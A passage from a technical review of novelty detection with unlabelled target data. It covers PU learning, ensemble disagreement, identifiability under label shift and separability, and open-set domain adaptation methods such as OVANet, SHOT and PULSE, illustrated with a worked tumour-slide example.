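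As a safeguard, Blanchard and colleagues also tried adding artificial points, spread evenly over the input space, to the batch. If the batch contains many novel inputs, they outweigh the artificial points, but if it contains none, the discriminator learns to separate source inputs from evenly spread points, which is the same as flagging rare inputs. At α = 0, discriminators trained with the added points ranked clearly ahead of the plain discriminator.

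### Positive-unlabelled learning and the need for α

PU learning starts from the same source and target data, with the known inputs as the labelled "positive" class. It tries to estimate how often a rule errs on the target, and then to find the rule with the lowest error. Let F be the fraction of known inputs that a rule flags and M the fraction of novel inputs that it accepts. Its error on the target is

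error = (1 − α) · F + α · M

The source data give F, but M is out of reach because no input carries the label "novel". The way round this is to count acceptances. If the rule accepts a fraction A_T of target inputs and A_S of source inputs, then A_T = (1 − α) · A_S + α · M, and so

error = (1 − α) · F + [A_T − (1 − α) · A_S]

This is the unbiased PU estimator (uPU), written for counts of errors, which smooth losses replace in training. In the first three-group example, a rule that flags only N accepts 0.931 of the target and 0.98 of the source. The bracketed term is 0.931 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 0, which is correct because the rule misses no new tumours. The total error is 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019, compared with 0.05 for a rule that flags nothing.

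With flexible models, the subtraction can make the estimated error negative, which a real error can never be. A large network can memorise its training slides, accepting every source slide and flagging every target slide. F and A_T are then 0 and A_S is 1, so the estimated error is −0.95. With losses that have no upper limit, the estimate can fall much further. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2025) often saw the estimated part fall towards negative infinity in their experiments for *Deep Positive-Unlabeled Anomaly Detection for Contaminated Unlabeled Data*, where the labelled class is the anomalies.

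The usual fix is nnPU, which Kiryo, Niu and colleagues proposed in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (2017). It replaces the bracket with zero whenever the bracket is negative. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (2020) describes how, when the bracket is negative, training also takes a step that raises it, which undoes some of the memorising. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning using Random Forests via Recursive Greedy Risk Minimization* (2022) measures the effect for ensembles of decision trees. On a CIFAR-10 task, uPU had an estimated error of −0.38 in training and a true error of 0.40 on test data, while nnPU had 0.00 and 0.16.

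The repair leaves other weaknesses. According to *Collective Loss Function for Positive and Unlabeled Learning* (2020), both estimators penalise mistakes on the unlabelled class too lightly. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) develops a new non-negative estimator for data in which one class is much rarer than the other and some unlabelled positive examples are hard to separate from negatives.

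Both uPU and nnPU need a value for α, but the discriminator can rank inputs without one. The rule with the lowest error flags an input when it is more likely novel than known, which happens when P_T/P_S exceeds 2(1 − α). With α = 0.05 this threshold is 1.9, so the rule flags group N, at 3.45, but not group B in the second version of the example, at 1.45. An engineer who wrongly assumed α = 0.30 would get a threshold of 1.4 and flag all of B, although about two in three of its slides show known tumours.

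Takahashi and colleagues treat α as known and refer to existing methods for estimating it. The three-group example suggests how to estimate it. In groups that contain no new tumours the ratio is 1 − α, so the lowest ratio, 0.95, gives α = 0.05. Blanchard and colleagues prove more generally that, for any rule, α is at least 1 − A_T/A_S. For the rule that flags only N, this bound is 1 − 0.931/0.98 = 0.05.

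This is only a lower bound. If the new tumour made up 10% of the target, but half its slides looked exactly like the mixture of known slides, the target shares in the table would be the same, and we could not tell the two cases apart with any amount of data. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, unless there are only finitely many possible inputs, no method can give a useful upper bound on α without further assumptions. A single estimate of α therefore depends on the assumption that at least one kind of input found in the known classes almost never occurs in the novel class.

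### Ensembles that disagree on novel inputs

A domain discriminator ignores the class labels in the source data, which contain information about what makes known inputs similar. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, use those labels in a method called ERD. It starts from a classifier trained on the source and proceeds in four steps:

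1. Copy the classifier several times, usually three.
2. For each copy, pick a different known class and give that label to every input in the unlabelled batch.
3. Train each copy further on the correctly labelled source data together with its falsely labelled batch, and stop at the point where accuracy on held-out known inputs is highest.
4. Flag an input as novel if the copies disagree about it.

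Suppose the first copy receives the whole batch labelled "type 1" and the second receives it labelled "type 2". The source has no labelled examples of the new tumours, so nothing contradicts the false labels, and the copies quickly learn to classify these tumours as type 1 and type 2 respectively. But a batch slide that really shows type 3 resembles many correctly labelled source slides, so a network can fit the false label only by memorising an exception. Networks tend to learn such exceptions late in training, so if training stops early enough, both copies still classify the slide as type 3.

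The copies need enough training for their predictions to differ on novel slides, but not so much that they also differ on known slides. Țifrea and colleagues prove that a suitable stopping point exists for a two-layer network when the data form well-separated clusters of similar size. Deeper networks trained on real images also fitted the false label on novel images before known ones. In one run on house numbers, accuracy on held-out known images began to fall after seven epochs, or passes through the data.

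The novelty score is the average distance between the class probabilities p and q of each pair of copies, where the distance is half the sum of |p_c − q_c| over all classes. For example, two copies with outputs (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) are 0.85 apart. Ordinary ensembles, which are sets of networks trained separately on the source, usually average the outputs first and measure how uncertain the average is. Averaging first loses much of the signal in ERD. Over six tests, its mean AUROC was 0.94 with the pairwise distance score and 0.77 with the uncertainty of the averaged output.

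The hardest of these tests split the classes of a single dataset into a known half and a novel half, so the known and novel classes look much alike. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Half of the unlabelled batch came from novel classes. MCD trains two classifiers to differ in their confidence on the batch, and the version of Mahalanobis tested here uses the batch to set its weights.

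| Method | Uses the batch | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERD | Yes | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Domain discriminator, stopped early | Yes | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| nnPU, given the true α | Yes | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| MCD, tuned on test novelties | Yes | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Mahalanobis | Yes | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Ordinary ensemble | No | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Using the batch did not always improve detection. On the CIFAR-10 halves, three of the five methods that used it did worse than the ordinary ensemble, and on CIFAR-100 only ERD did better. Scott and Blanchard's *Novelty Detection: Unlabeled Data Definitely Help*, a forerunner of the 2010 theory, makes a more favourable claim, but its result is about the best detector that ample data allow. A network trained on thousands of images can fall far short of that detector.

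The simpler discriminator reached 0.85 on CIFAR-10 with the same images and without α, so nnPU's failure there was not due to a lack of information in the batch. Țifrea and colleagues suggest that methods that ignore class labels tend to represent known and novel inputs alike when the known data consist of many diverse classes. That fits the CIFAR results but doesn't explain why nnPU did best of all on house numbers, where the discriminator did worst. The outcome therefore also seems to depend on details of training.

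Even ERD is far from ready for use as an alarm on such data. On the CIFAR-10 halves, with the threshold set to catch 95% of novel images, it also flagged 43% of the known ones, compared with 61% for the ordinary ensemble. If those rates held at a hospital where 5% of images were novel (α = 0.05), about one in ten flagged images would be novel.

Țifrea and colleagues also ran ERD on a medical benchmark where the novel classes were unseen diseases. Its average AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the best earlier method. They have in mind a hospital that collects its X-rays for a week and then updates the detector. In their image tests, the update took about five minutes on two graphics processors. ERD worked across a broad range of proportions of novel examples and with batches of only 1,000 images. It isn't suited to real-time decisions, or to anomalies so rare that the batch contains hardly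 any.

### When unlabelled data provably help

Du, Fang and colleagues (2024) analyse their method, SAL (Separate And Learn), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* SAL first tries to pick the novel inputs out of the batch, then trains on them. It starts with a classifier trained on the source and averages its gradients over the training data. A gradient describes how the network's weights would have to change to fit an input better. For each batch input, SAL computes the gradient for the class that the classifier predicts and subtracts the average. It then finds the single direction in which these differences are largest overall. Inputs that lie far along this direction become candidate outliers, with the cut-off set so that, for example, 95% of source inputs fall below it. Finally, SAL trains a second classifier to separate the source data from the candidates.

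Du and colleagues bound both errors of the first step, which are discarding known inputs as outliers and overlooking novel ones. The bounds are small under three conditions. The known classes must be easy to classify, both samples must be large, and the average gradients of batch and source must differ enough. If R is the lowest loss that any classifier of the chosen kind can achieve on the known classes, and β measures how abruptly gradients can change, a sufficient gap is

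ζ ≥ 2.011 · √(8βR) + 1.011 · √α

When R is close to zero, the required gap is about 0.23 for α = 0.05 and 0.71 for α = 0.5. The required gap shrinks roughly with the square root of α, but without shift the actual gap shrinks faster, in proportion to α, so the condition becomes harder to meet as the novel class becomes rarer. Du and colleagues report that the condition held easily when CIFAR-100 was the source and photographs of textures were the novel class.

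However, the theorem requires large samples. Halving α at least quadruples the data needed to keep the same bound on missed novel inputs, and the amount needed also grows with the number of weights in the network. These experiments used 25,000 labelled images, far fewer than the number of weights in a modern network, so the theorem shows which quantities matter but does not guarantee a particular error rate.

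The first step was quite inaccurate, but its errors had little effect on the final detector. With textures at α = 0.05, the first step missed 37% of the novel images and wrongly selected 3.1% of the known ones, so only about half of the candidates were novel. The final detector still accepted only 5.8% of novel images as known (FPR95), and this figure hardly changed for any α up to 1. The known images among the candidates probably do little harm to the second classifier because the source data contain many similar images with the opposite label.

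With CIFAR-100 as the source and α = 0.1, SAL had an average FPR95 of 1.9% across five collections of novel images. ASH, the best method that does not use the batch, had 42.8%, even though the methods without it had twice as many labelled images. WOODS, an earlier method that also trains on the batch, had 7.8%. SAL's gradient score alone, without the second step of training on the candidates, gave 33.6%, so most of SAL's gain came from that step.

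These collections contain textures, scenes and house numbers, which look quite unlike the images in CIFAR-100. When Du and colleagues split CIFAR-100 itself into known and novel halves, FPR95 rose to 29.7% and AUROC was 0.93. This AUROC is well above ERD's 0.81 on the same split, but the two experiments used different networks and batches, so the results don't show which method is better.

The same two steps can also work on text. In *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, Du (2025) applies them to unlabelled answers from language models. HaloScope uses a model's internal representations to estimate which answers are untrue, then trains a truthfulness classifier on those estimates.

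SAL gains more when the batch contains the new class it must later detect. In another test with CIFAR-10 as the source, Du and colleagues filled the novel part of the batch with random images from the internet and tested on other collections. SAL's FPR95 was 4.9% on house numbers and 11.6% on textures, compared with 0.02% and 0.9% when the batch contained images from those same collections. KNN+, which measures distances to the nearest source images and uses no batch, did better, with 3.0% and 9.7%. SAL kept an advantage on photographs of places, with 14.8% against 24.7% for KNN+. A hospital that updates its detector on this month's slides therefore improves its chances of finding a new tumour type in those slides, but may gain little against a different type that appears next month.

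## When can a new class be told apart from a shifted known class?

Ranking slides by P_T/P_S found the new tumour only because the known tumours had not shifted. Now suppose the second hospital sees far more group B tumours, so that its slides of known tumours are half A and half B. The new tumour again makes up 5% of all slides, and all of its slides are in group N.

| Group | Source share | Target share | Ratio P_T/P_S | Content of the target slides |
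|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.475 | 0.54 | Known tumours |
| B | 0.10 | 0.475 | 4.75 | Known tumours |
| N | 0.02 | 0.05 | 2.5 | New tumour |

An ideal domain discriminator now ranks B above N. A pathologist working down its list of 1,000 slides sees 475 known tumours before reaching a new one. Half of the known slides score higher than the new tumour and half lower, so the AUROC is 0.5. Collecting more slides would not help, because these ratios are already exact.

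### Several explanations for the same slides

The target shares in the table fit at least three accounts of what happened at the second hospital:

- The new tumour is in group N and makes up 5% of the slides.
- The new tumour is in group B and makes up 47.5% of the slides, while the known tumours are now about 90% A and 10% N.
- There is no new tumour, and the known tumours have shifted to 47.5% A, 47.5% B and 5% N.

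All three predict the same source data and the same unlabelled target data, so no calculation on those data can choose between them.

In *Birds of an Odd Feather*, Wald and Saria (2023) give a general proof based on this ambiguity. They take two distributions, Q and D, that some detector can separate perfectly, and build two problems with the same source data and α = 0.5. In one, the known classes in the target follow Q and the novel class follows D. In the other, Q and D swap roles. The target is an equal mixture of Q and D in both problems, so an algorithm receives the same data and cannot tell them apart. A detector with error r on one problem has error 1 − r on the other, so the algorithm's average error is at least 0.5 on at least one of them, which is no better than random guessing.

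In both problems, new and known inputs differ enough for a perfect detector to exist, but the learner cannot tell which of the two groups is new. Any guarantee must therefore depend on an assumption about how the known classes can change.

### When only the class proportions change

Label shift is the most restrictive assumption considered here. Garg and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the target data determine the share of every class, including the novel one, if either of two conditions holds.

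Strong positivity requires a set of inputs, X_sp, that never come from the novel class. Each input in X_sp can come from only one known class, and every known class has at least one such input. In symbols, p_t(X_sp | y = k + 1) = 0, and the matrix of values p_s(x | y), with a row for each input in X_sp and a column for each known class, is diagonal and has full rank. Outside X_sp, the known and novel classes can overlap freely.

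Separability requires a set X_sep that contains everything the source can produce (p_s(X_sep) = 1) and nothing the novel class can produce (p_t(X_sep | y = k + 1) = 0). The known classes can overlap, but the matrix must have full column rank. No known class's distribution can therefore be a weighted combination of the others, since their shares would then be ambiguous.

Under strong positivity, the share of a known class j in the target is the smallest value of p_t(x) / p_s(x | y = j) over all inputs that the class can produce. In the three-group example, suppose all source slides in A and N are tumour type 1 and all those in B are type 2. Every type 2 slide falls in B, so type 2 has a target share of 0.475. Of the type 1 slides, 0.88/0.90 = 0.978 fall in A, so type 1 has a target share of 0.475 ÷ 0.978 = 0.486. That leaves 0.039 for the new tumour, all of it in group N.

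The source labels make it possible to identify the extra slides in B as a known tumour type that has become more common. A domain discriminator cannot do this because it ignores labels. The example slightly violates label shift because known type 1 tumours appear in group N at the first hospital but not at the second, so the estimate is 0.039 instead of 0.05.

Garg and colleagues also give a condition, weak positivity, that the data must meet whenever every class is present in the target. It requires a set of inputs that is free of the novel class and on which the known classes are linearly independent. Weak positivity is not enough by itself. In one of their examples, with five possible inputs and two known classes, the same data are consistent with a novel-class share of either 40% or 31%. Each solution has its own set of inputs free of the novel class, and there is no way to tell from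 the data which set is right.

Label shift is a reasonable assumption when the measuring process stays the same and only the mix of cases changes. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) makes this assumption and gives the example of a face recognition system that controls access to a building. Authorised staff may appear more or less often than in the training data, and visitors or intruders form the novel class. Moving the camera would change the measuring process, so the assumption would fail.

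### When the known classes also change in appearance

Strong positivity is no longer sufficient when the known classes can undergo any background shift. Chaudhari and colleagues prove this using an example with only four possible inputs. The table shows one set of numbers that fits their example.

| Kind of slide | Tumour type in the source | Source share | Target share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Type 1 | 0.800 | 0 |
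| 2 | Type 2 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 3 | Type 2 | 0.011 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Type 1 | 0.089 | 0.5 |

Either kind 3 shows known tumours and kind 4 the new one, or the other way round. Strong positivity holds in both cases, because only type 1 produces slides of kind 1, only type 2 produces slides of kind 2, and the new tumour produces neither. Under label shift, an algorithm could use those slides to work out how common each known type is in the target, but here the known tumours in the target no longer produce them. The two cases give identical data, so even an algorithm that is told α is 0.5 will be wrong about one if it is right about the other.

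This result, Lemma 1 of their paper, is stronger than Wald and Saria's impossibility proof because it rules out a guarantee even when strong positivity holds.

Chaudhari and colleagues replace strong positivity with their own version of separability. Some detector must separate novel from known inputs without error on the target, and any change in the known classes must be a background shift, within the support of the source. Taken literally, this assumption holds in both versions of the four-kind problem, because a rule that flags the right kind of slide makes no errors on the target, and the source contains slides of both kind 3 and kind 4.

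Separability excludes the counterexample only if it also means that the source never produces inputs like those of the novel class. Garg and colleagues include this requirement through p_s(X_sep) = 1, and Wald and Saria state it as disjoint supports. Both versions of the four-kind problem violate it, because the new tumour resembles 1.1% of the source slides in one and 8.9% in the other. Chaudhari and colleagues evidently intend this stronger meaning, since they argue that an ideal discriminator assigns novel inputs to the target with probability 1, which is true only if the source has none like them.

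Under this requirement, a target input is novel exactly when the source could not have produced it. Wald and Saria prove that the novel-class share α is then the fraction of the target that falls outside the support of the source. If group N had no source slides, its ratio P_T/P_S would be infinite and it would rank above B, however much B had grown. Telling the known tumour types apart after a shift requires further assumptions from ordinary domain adaptation.

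Some work on PU learning instead assumes "invariance of order", which means roughly that the more common an input is in the source relative to the target, the less likely it is to be novel. The three-group example violates this assumption because B has grown more than N. Wald and Saria object that the assumption treats the two datasets asymmetrically, whereas it should be possible to detect a new patient group whether it appears at hospital A or hospital B.

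### When rare inputs stay rare

Strict separability has two practical weaknesses. It excludes the three-group example, where 2% of the source slides look like the new tumour. It also depends on whether a kind of slide never appears in the source or almost never does, which no finite sample can settle. Suppose one source slide in 10,000 has a certain stain, and half of the known slides at the second hospital have it. The supports overlap as required, but a sample of 1,000 source slides has about a 90% chance of containing none with the stain, in which case the stained known slides look just like a new class to the learner.

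Wald and Saria therefore assume that events which are rare in the source stay fairly rare among the known inputs in the target. They call this "scarcity of unicorns". Let H be the set of detectors under consideration, and β a small false-alarm rate chosen in advance. For every detector in H that flags at most a fraction β of the source, compare the fraction F_S of source inputs that it flags with the fraction F_T of known target inputs that it flags. The assumption is that

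2 · |F_S − F_T| ≤ ε_shift

for all these detectors.

In the three-group example with β = 0.02, only N is rare enough to flag. It makes up 2% of the source and none of the known target slides, so ε_shift can be as small as 0.04. With β = 0.10, a detector could flag B, which rises from 10% to 50%, and ε_shift would have to be at least 0.8.

What the learner finds also depends on β, the largest fraction of the source it may flag. Wald and Saria's learning rule flags as much of the target as possible within that limit. With β = 0.02 it flags N, and with β = 0.10 it flags B. The right β is the best detector's false-alarm rate on the source, which the learner cannot determine from unlabelled data.

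To see why this rule can work, let Q be the fraction of all target inputs that a detector flags. Its error on the target is

error = α − Q + 2(1 − α) · F_T

Flagging N gives an error rate of 0.05 − 0.05 + 0 = 0. Flagging B gives 0.05 − 0.475 + 2 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, which matches 475 false alarms and 50 missed tumours among 1,000 slides. The learner can measure Q on the target data, and α doesn't affect which detector is best when F_T is close to zero. The learner can't measure F_T, but it can measure F_S on the source data, and the assumption limits how far apart the two can be. It can therefore choose the detector with the largest Q among those that keep F_S small.

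Wald and Saria prove that, with probability at least 1 − 4δ, the detector chosen by this rule satisfies

error ≤ error* + 4ε_shift + 2(β − β*) + C_S + C_T + √(2 ln(1/δ)) · (1/√n_S + 1/√n_T)

The terms have the following meanings:

- error* is the error of the best detector in H, and is zero if some detector separates the novel class perfectly.
- 4ε_shift is the cost of the shift. More data cannot reduce it for a given β.
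- 2(β − β*) is the cost of setting β above β*, the best detector's false-alarm rate on the source.
- C_S and C_T are the Rademacher complexities of H, which measure how well its detectors can fit random labels on source and target samples.
- The last term reflects chance variation in samples of n_S source and n_T target inputs.

The proof also requires β to exceed β* by a margin that shrinks as the source sample grows. Otherwise, sampling noise could make the best detector appear to break the limit. So β should be slightly above zero even under strict separability, where β* is zero.

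The bound identifies the sources of error, but it gives only a weak guarantee when the novel class is rare. With 10,000 source slides and 1,000 target slides, the last term is 0.12 for a guarantee that holds with 95% probability. If α = 0.05, a detector that flags nothing has an error of only 0.05. Reducing the last term to 0.01 would take about 350,000 slides from each hospital. Large neural networks also fit random labels easily, which makes C_S and C_T large, and Chaudhari and colleagues note that the result doesn't extend to such models.

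The size of the shift matters in the same way. If ε_shift could be 0.06, the known tumours alone could account for the rise of group N from 2% to 5%. To be detectable, a new class must add more inputs to some rare group than the assumed shift could add by itself.

### What source data alone can guarantee

All these results assume the learner has a batch of target data. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study what is possible without one, even when the known classes do not shift. They call the problem learnable if some algorithm, given enough source data, comes arbitrarily close to the best detector of its kind for every novel class under consideration. The same sample size must be enough for all of these classes.

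If novel and known inputs can overlap without restriction, the problem is not learnable, whether success is measured by classification error or AUROC. The best ranking depends on whether a new tumour falls in group B or group N, but the source data are the same in both cases.

Even when the new class shares no inputs with the source, a method cannot always learn to detect it. For standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable in this case if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. With finitely many inputs, a large enough sample will include everything the source can produce. Digital images meet the finiteness condition, but even a 32 by 32 pixel colour image can take 256 to the power of 3,072 values, so the theorem guarantees nothing for samples of realistic size.

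Fang and colleagues also find cases where detection is learnable, for example when there are only finitely many possible source distributions and a compatibility condition holds. They conclude that it is learnable for images when the new classes differ clearly from the known ones in both content and style. This covers tests such as telling house numbers from CIFAR10 images, but not detecting a new tumour on a slide with the usual stain. They don't expect any single algorithm to work in every case.

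The negative results are partly due to a strict definition of learnability. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) distinguishes uniform from non-uniform learnability. In learning theory, non-uniform learnability roughly means that the amount of data required can depend on the case at hand. The paper shows that several impossibility results become positive under the non-uniform definition, and it gives algorithms for every learnable case. However, a developer who knows nothing about the future novel class would find it hard to set in advance a sample size that depends on that class.

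### Where the assumptions are plausible

Wald and Saria describe a hospital in Michigan whose tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening complication, began raising too many alarms at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The hospital eventually turned it off. Patients with COVID-19 were a new group, but the other patients had changed too. At first only people with urgent needs came in, and patients with planned operations returned later.

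To treat this as label shift, the hospital would have to define every patient group whose share had changed and label its past patients by group. The rare-event assumption doesn't require these labels, but it could fail if a type of patient who was rare before the pandemic became common for reasons unrelated to COVID-19.

Researchers can check separability in an experiment by training a classifier with the true labels of the novel class. Wald and Saria found that such a classifier was almost perfect on single-cell gene measurements, but not on intensive-care records, where doctors diagnose some conditions from information missing from the records. Chaudhari and colleagues treated an AUROC and AUPRC above 0.98 as good separation, and the classifier did not reach that threshold on their product-review data. A hospital looking for an unknown tumour cannot run this check, because it has no labelled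 examples of it.

Chaudhari and colleagues think separability holds at least approximately in many problems, such as finding new visual concepts. Garg and colleagues think that on many benchmarks it is more natural to expect each known class to have some inputs of its own, as strong positivity requires. Their methods based on strong positivity were also more stable in early experiments. However, strong positivity helps only under label shift, since Lemma 1 shows that the guarantee no longer holds once appearance can change.

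ε_shift is easier to investigate if a third hospital has slides that almost certainly contain no new tumour. Wald and Saria show how to estimate the divergence between the first hospital and the third by searching for a detector that flags few slides at the first and as many as possible at the third. This estimate gives a limit for the second hospital only if its known slides have shifted no more than those at the third.

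A new scanner that produces images unlike any in the source violates all of these assumptions. The known tumours no longer look the same, which rules out label shift, and they lie outside the support of the source, which rules out separability. Known and new tumours both have an infinite ratio P_T/P_S. The rare-event assumption also fails if any detector in H can recognise the scanner, because that detector flags no source slides and every target slide of a known tumour.

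That last failure depends on H. If the detectors use only features that the scanner doesn't affect, such as the shape and arrangement of cells, the known tumours may still resemble those in the source data, and the assumption can hold. But these features must also distinguish the new tumour from the known ones, and the hospital cannot confirm that they do from its unlabelled slides. It is safer to label some slides of known tumours from the new scanner and add enough of them to the source data that such images are no longer rare.

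## How do adaptive methods handle a new class and a shift together?

In the shifted three-group example, a domain discriminator ranks known tumour types that have become more common above a rare new type. Adaptive methods address this in three ways. Alignment methods change the network's features until the known classes look the same in source and target. Label-shift methods reweight the source data to match the target's class proportions. Constrained methods don't correct the shift, but limit how much of the source data a detector may flag as new.

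### Aligning features without absorbing the new class

Ordinary domain adaptation often aligns features by adversarial training. The network's feature extractor turns each image into a list of features, and a domain discriminator predicts from these whether the image came from the source or the target. Training improves the discriminator's predictions while adjusting the feature extractor to make them less accurate. Once the discriminator does no better than chance, source and target images have similar features, and a classifier trained on the source should also work on the target.

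Aligning target features with source features also moves the features of new classes onto those of known ones. Saito and colleagues measured this effect on three pairs of digit datasets, with the digits 0 to 4 as known classes and 5 to 9 as new ones. They trained one network on source images alone and another with adversarial alignment, then used the same kind of classifier, which can reject inputs as unknown, on the features of each. Alignment raised average accuracy on the known digits from 57.7% to 69.4%, but the fraction of new digits recognised as unknown fell from 65.7% to 15.3%.

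Their own method, which Chaudhari and colleagues call BODA in their comparisons, lets a target image either join the known classes or move away from them. The classifier has k + 1 outputs, the last of which stands for "unknown". If p is the probability that it gives to "unknown" for a target image, the loss on that image is

L = −t · log p − (1 − t) · log(1 − p), with t = 0.5

The whole network trains on source images in the usual way. On target images, the classifier's weights change to lower L, which moves p towards 0.5, while the feature extractor's weights change to raise L, which moves p away from 0.5. A gradient reversal layer between the two flips the sign of the gradient, so one training step performs both updates.

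The loss L is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 1.20 at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, so the feature extractor can raise L by moving p in either direction. Images that resemble the source classes tend to move towards a known class, and the others towards "unknown". With t = 1, only a lower p would raise L, and the method would go back to aligning all target images with the source classes. With t = 0.5, average accuracy on the digits was 81.7% for the known classes and 85.9% for the new ones.

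Training moves a target image toward "known" or "unknown" depending on how much it resembles the source images, so an image can move the wrong way. In a test with vehicles as the known classes, the network labelled some pictures of people and horses as motorcycles, which Saito and colleagues attribute to the people who often appear in motorcycle images. Conversely, a known tumour with an unfamiliar stain could be labelled unknown. If it starts out closer to "unknown", training will push it further that way, because the loss on target images contains no information about which direction is right.

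A method can learn features that separate new classes from known ones, yet its classifier can still put the boundary between them in the wrong place. This happened with BODA in another test, which used house-number digits and had no shift between labelled and unlabelled images. BODA recognised only 19.2% of the new digits, but when Saito and colleagues trained a separate rejecting classifier on BODA's features, it recognised 93.1%.

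### Learning the threshold from the known classes

OVANet, the method of Saito and Saenko, derives its rejection threshold from the distances between known classes. Next to an ordinary classifier, it trains a "one-vs-all" classifier for each known class c, which gives the probability q_c that an image belongs to c and not to anything else. For a source image of class y, the loss of these classifiers is

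−log q_y − log(1 − max_{j≠y} q_j)

The second term corrects only the wrong class that currently fits the image best. Suppose tumour types 1 and 2 look alike and type 3 looks different. The boundary around type 1 must fall between types 1 and 2. If training corrected all wrong classes equally, the many easy comparisons with type 3 could leave the boundary too far out, and new tumour types would fall inside it.

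The target images enter through a second loss, the entropy of each one-vs-all classifier, averaged over the classes:

−q_c · log q_c − (1 − q_c) · log(1 − q_c)

Lowering the entropy of the one-vs-all classifiers pushes each probability q_c towards 0 or 1. Doing the same to an ordinary classifier would force every image into a known class, because its probabilities must add up to 1. One-vs-all probabilities can all be close to 0, so a new tumour can remain outside every known class. When the system classifies an image, the ordinary classifier picks the most likely known class, and the one-vs-all classifier for that class accepts or rejects the image.

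Saito and Saenko also ran OVANet without the entropy loss, which shows how much the unlabelled images contribute. On a version of the Office images where the target also lacked ten of the source classes, the average H-score was 77.9% without this loss and 86.5% with it. The best earlier method reached 84.8%. The gain varied widely between pairs of collections. Adding the loss raised the score from 69.6% to 85.8% when the source was Amazon pictures and the target was photographs taken with a good camera, but only from 79.9% to 80.1% in the reverse direction.

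Entropy minimisation makes the network's existing predictions more confident, whether or not they are correct. If a shifted slide from a known class starts with a q_c of 0.7, its q_c will probably move towards 1, which is right, but if it starts at 0.3, its q_c will move towards 0 and the slide will become a confident false alarm. OVANet therefore needs the source-trained classifiers to be roughly right on the target from the start.

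### Adapting without the source data

The first hospital may be willing to share its trained model but not its patients' slides. Source-free methods adapt such a model using only unlabelled target data. The best known is SHOT, from *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (Liang, Hu and Feng, 2020). It freezes the final classification layer and retrains the feature extractor until the target features fit that layer. Apart from the weights on its terms, its loss is

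(average entropy of the individual predictions) − (entropy of the average prediction) + (pseudo-label loss)

The first term rewards confident predictions. By itself it could lead the network to label every slide "type 1", but the second term penalises this because the average prediction would then have zero entropy. Pseudo-labels are labels that the method assigns to target inputs and then trains on.

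SHOT in this form has no "unknown" output. Its open-set variant sets a threshold on entropy, labels the uncertain target inputs "unknown" and adapts on the rest. The network therefore learns nothing about what the new classes look like. Nejjar, Dong and Fink (2024), in *Recall and Refine*, try to correct this with a method called RRDA, which proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the features of the target images with the source model.
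2. Alter copies of these features by gradient descent until the source classifier is highly uncertain about them. These serve as synthetic examples of new classes, and a clustering algorithm sorts them into k groups.
3. Alter other copies until the classifier confidently assigns them to a known class, and repeat this for each known class.
4. Train a new classifier with 2k outputs on the synthetic features, k for the known classes and k for the groups of unknowns.
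5. Adapt the model with an ordinary source-free method, and treat any prediction among the k extra classes as "unknown".

The table gives H-scores in per cent for two source-free methods, each with an entropy threshold and with RRDA. AaD, the second method, makes each image's prediction more like those of its nearest neighbours and less like those of other images.

| Dataset | SHOT, threshold | SHOT, RRDA | AaD, threshold | AaD, RRDA |
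|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 88.2 | 93.8 | 86.4 | 94.4 |
| Office-Home | 61.9 | 70.0 | 64.1 | 66.9 |
| VisDA | 56.0 | 78.7 | 62.4 | 68.4 |

On Office-31, RRDA even beat the methods that also train on the source data, the best of which scored 89.5%. Altering the features was essential. When Nejjar and colleagues instead trained the new classifier on real target features with high entropy, SHOT scored 86.5%, lower than with a simple threshold. Accuracy also fell on some classes. On VisDA, SHOT's accuracy rose from 17.9% to 74.3% on trucks but fell from 78.6% to 66.8% on cars.

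New classes make up 10 of the 20 target classes in Office-31, 40 of 65 in Office-Home and 6 of 12 in VisDA. SHOT's second term is lowest when the predictions spread evenly over all the outputs, so with k known and k extra classes it pushes the model to label half of the target data "unknown". That proportion is roughly right for these benchmarks, but in a hospital where 5% of slides show a new tumour, it would encourage false alarms.

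### Correcting the class proportions first

PULSE, by Garg and colleagues, assumes label shift, so it can remove the shift from the source data before detecting the new class.

PULSE first trains an ordinary classifier on the source and estimates how common each known class is in the target. For type 1 tumours, it takes the fraction of target slides that the classifier assigns to type 1 with very high confidence, and divides it by the fraction of source type 1 slides that pass the same cut-off. This estimate is accurate if almost all target slides above the cut-off are type 1. In the three-group example, the estimated target shares of the two known tumours are 0.486 for type 1 and 0.475 for type 2.

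PULSE then uses only the ratio of these two numbers. It resamples the source to match that ratio, which lowers type 1 from 90% of the source to 51% and raises type 2 from 10% to 49%.

| Group | Original source share | Resampled source share | Target share | Ratio of target to resampled source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.494 | 0.475 | 0.96 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.494 | 0.475 | 0.96 |
| N | 0.02 | 0.011 | 0.05 | 4.45 |

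After the source is resampled, group B no longer stands out, and a discriminator between the resampled source and the target ranks group N first. This leaves a positive-unlabelled problem without shift.

PULSE alternates between estimating α, the share of target slides that are novel, and training the discriminator. If the current estimate is 0.05, each training pass uses only the 5% of target slides that best fit the label "novel". This keeps a large network from memorising known target slides as novel. Garg and colleagues prove that the procedure finds a perfect linear detector when the data follow two well-separated Gaussian distributions and the sample is unlimited.

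The final step combines the two models. Let d be the discriminator's probability that a slide shows a known tumour, s_j the source classifier's probability for type j, and w_j the factor by which resampling changed the share of type j. The final probabilities are

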